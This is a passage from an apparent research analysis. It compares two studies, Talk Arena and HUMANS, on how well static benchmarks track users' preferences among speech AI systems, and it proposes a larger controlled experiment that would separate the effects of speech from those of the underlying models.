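| Systems | 6 | 7 |
| Interaction | One spoken request | Ten-minute conversation |
| Answers | Written | Spoken |
| Human measure | Votes between two systems | Satisfaction with one system, from 1 to 6 |
| Static measure | 20 benchmarks, one at a time | Average of 40 tasks |
| Correlation with users | At most 0.49 (Spearman) | 0.85 (Pearson) |

GPT-4o was the only large audio model in both studies, and they may have used different versions of it. Both studies also included a pipeline, but with different speech recognizers and text models.

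The type of correlation explains little of the difference, since the HUMANS averages have a Spearman correlation of about 0.81 with satisfaction. Averaging the tests doesn't explain it either. Averaging Talk Arena's published scores on 14 tasks in the same way, with transcription counted as one minus the error rate, gives a Spearman correlation of −0.37 with the users' ranking. The pipeline and DiVA, which users liked best, have the two lowest averages.

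The choice of systems probably matters more. If Li and colleagues had kept PandaGPT and NExT-GPT and users had ranked them last, the correlation would have risen from −0.37 to 0.43. Gan and colleagues included a clearly weaker system, Ultravox, which raised their correlation. The tests also differed. The HUMANS collection included dialogue and multi-step function calling, which are closer to what its participants did.

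Chance could account for much of the remaining difference. On the atanh scale used for confidence intervals, the correlations of 0.81 and −0.37 are 1.52 apart, with an approximate 95% margin of 1.50. That margin is too narrow for Spearman correlations, so even this large difference is not clearly significant.

Samples of six and seven systems are too small to establish that static benchmarks predict preference less well in speech than in text. The 0.85 correlation in the HUMANS study equals the highest correlation for MMLU in small groups of strong text models.

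A fair comparison of text and speech would use the same language models for both. Researchers could connect about 30 text models of widely varying quality to the same speech recognizer and synthesizer. One group of users would type requests and read the answers, a second would speak and read, and a third would speak and listen. All three groups would use the same voting procedure, and the researchers would correlate each group's ranking of the models with the same benchmark scores.

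If text and speech were tested on separate sets of models, each set would need about 29 models before a difference between correlations of 0.8 and 0.5 exceeded its 95% margin of error. Using the same models throughout should make the comparison more precise, because an unusual selection of models would affect every correlation in a similar way.

If the correlation is lower in the second group than in the first, that would suggest the cause is speech recognition or the different requests people make when they speak. If it is lower in the third group than in the second, that would suggest the cause is the voice, the delay or the experience of listening. The researchers could then add models that take sound directly as input and test whether they behave differently from pipelines. Sierra calls a comparison with pipelines the cleanest way to separate the effects of speech from those of a model's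 architecture, but has not yet published one.
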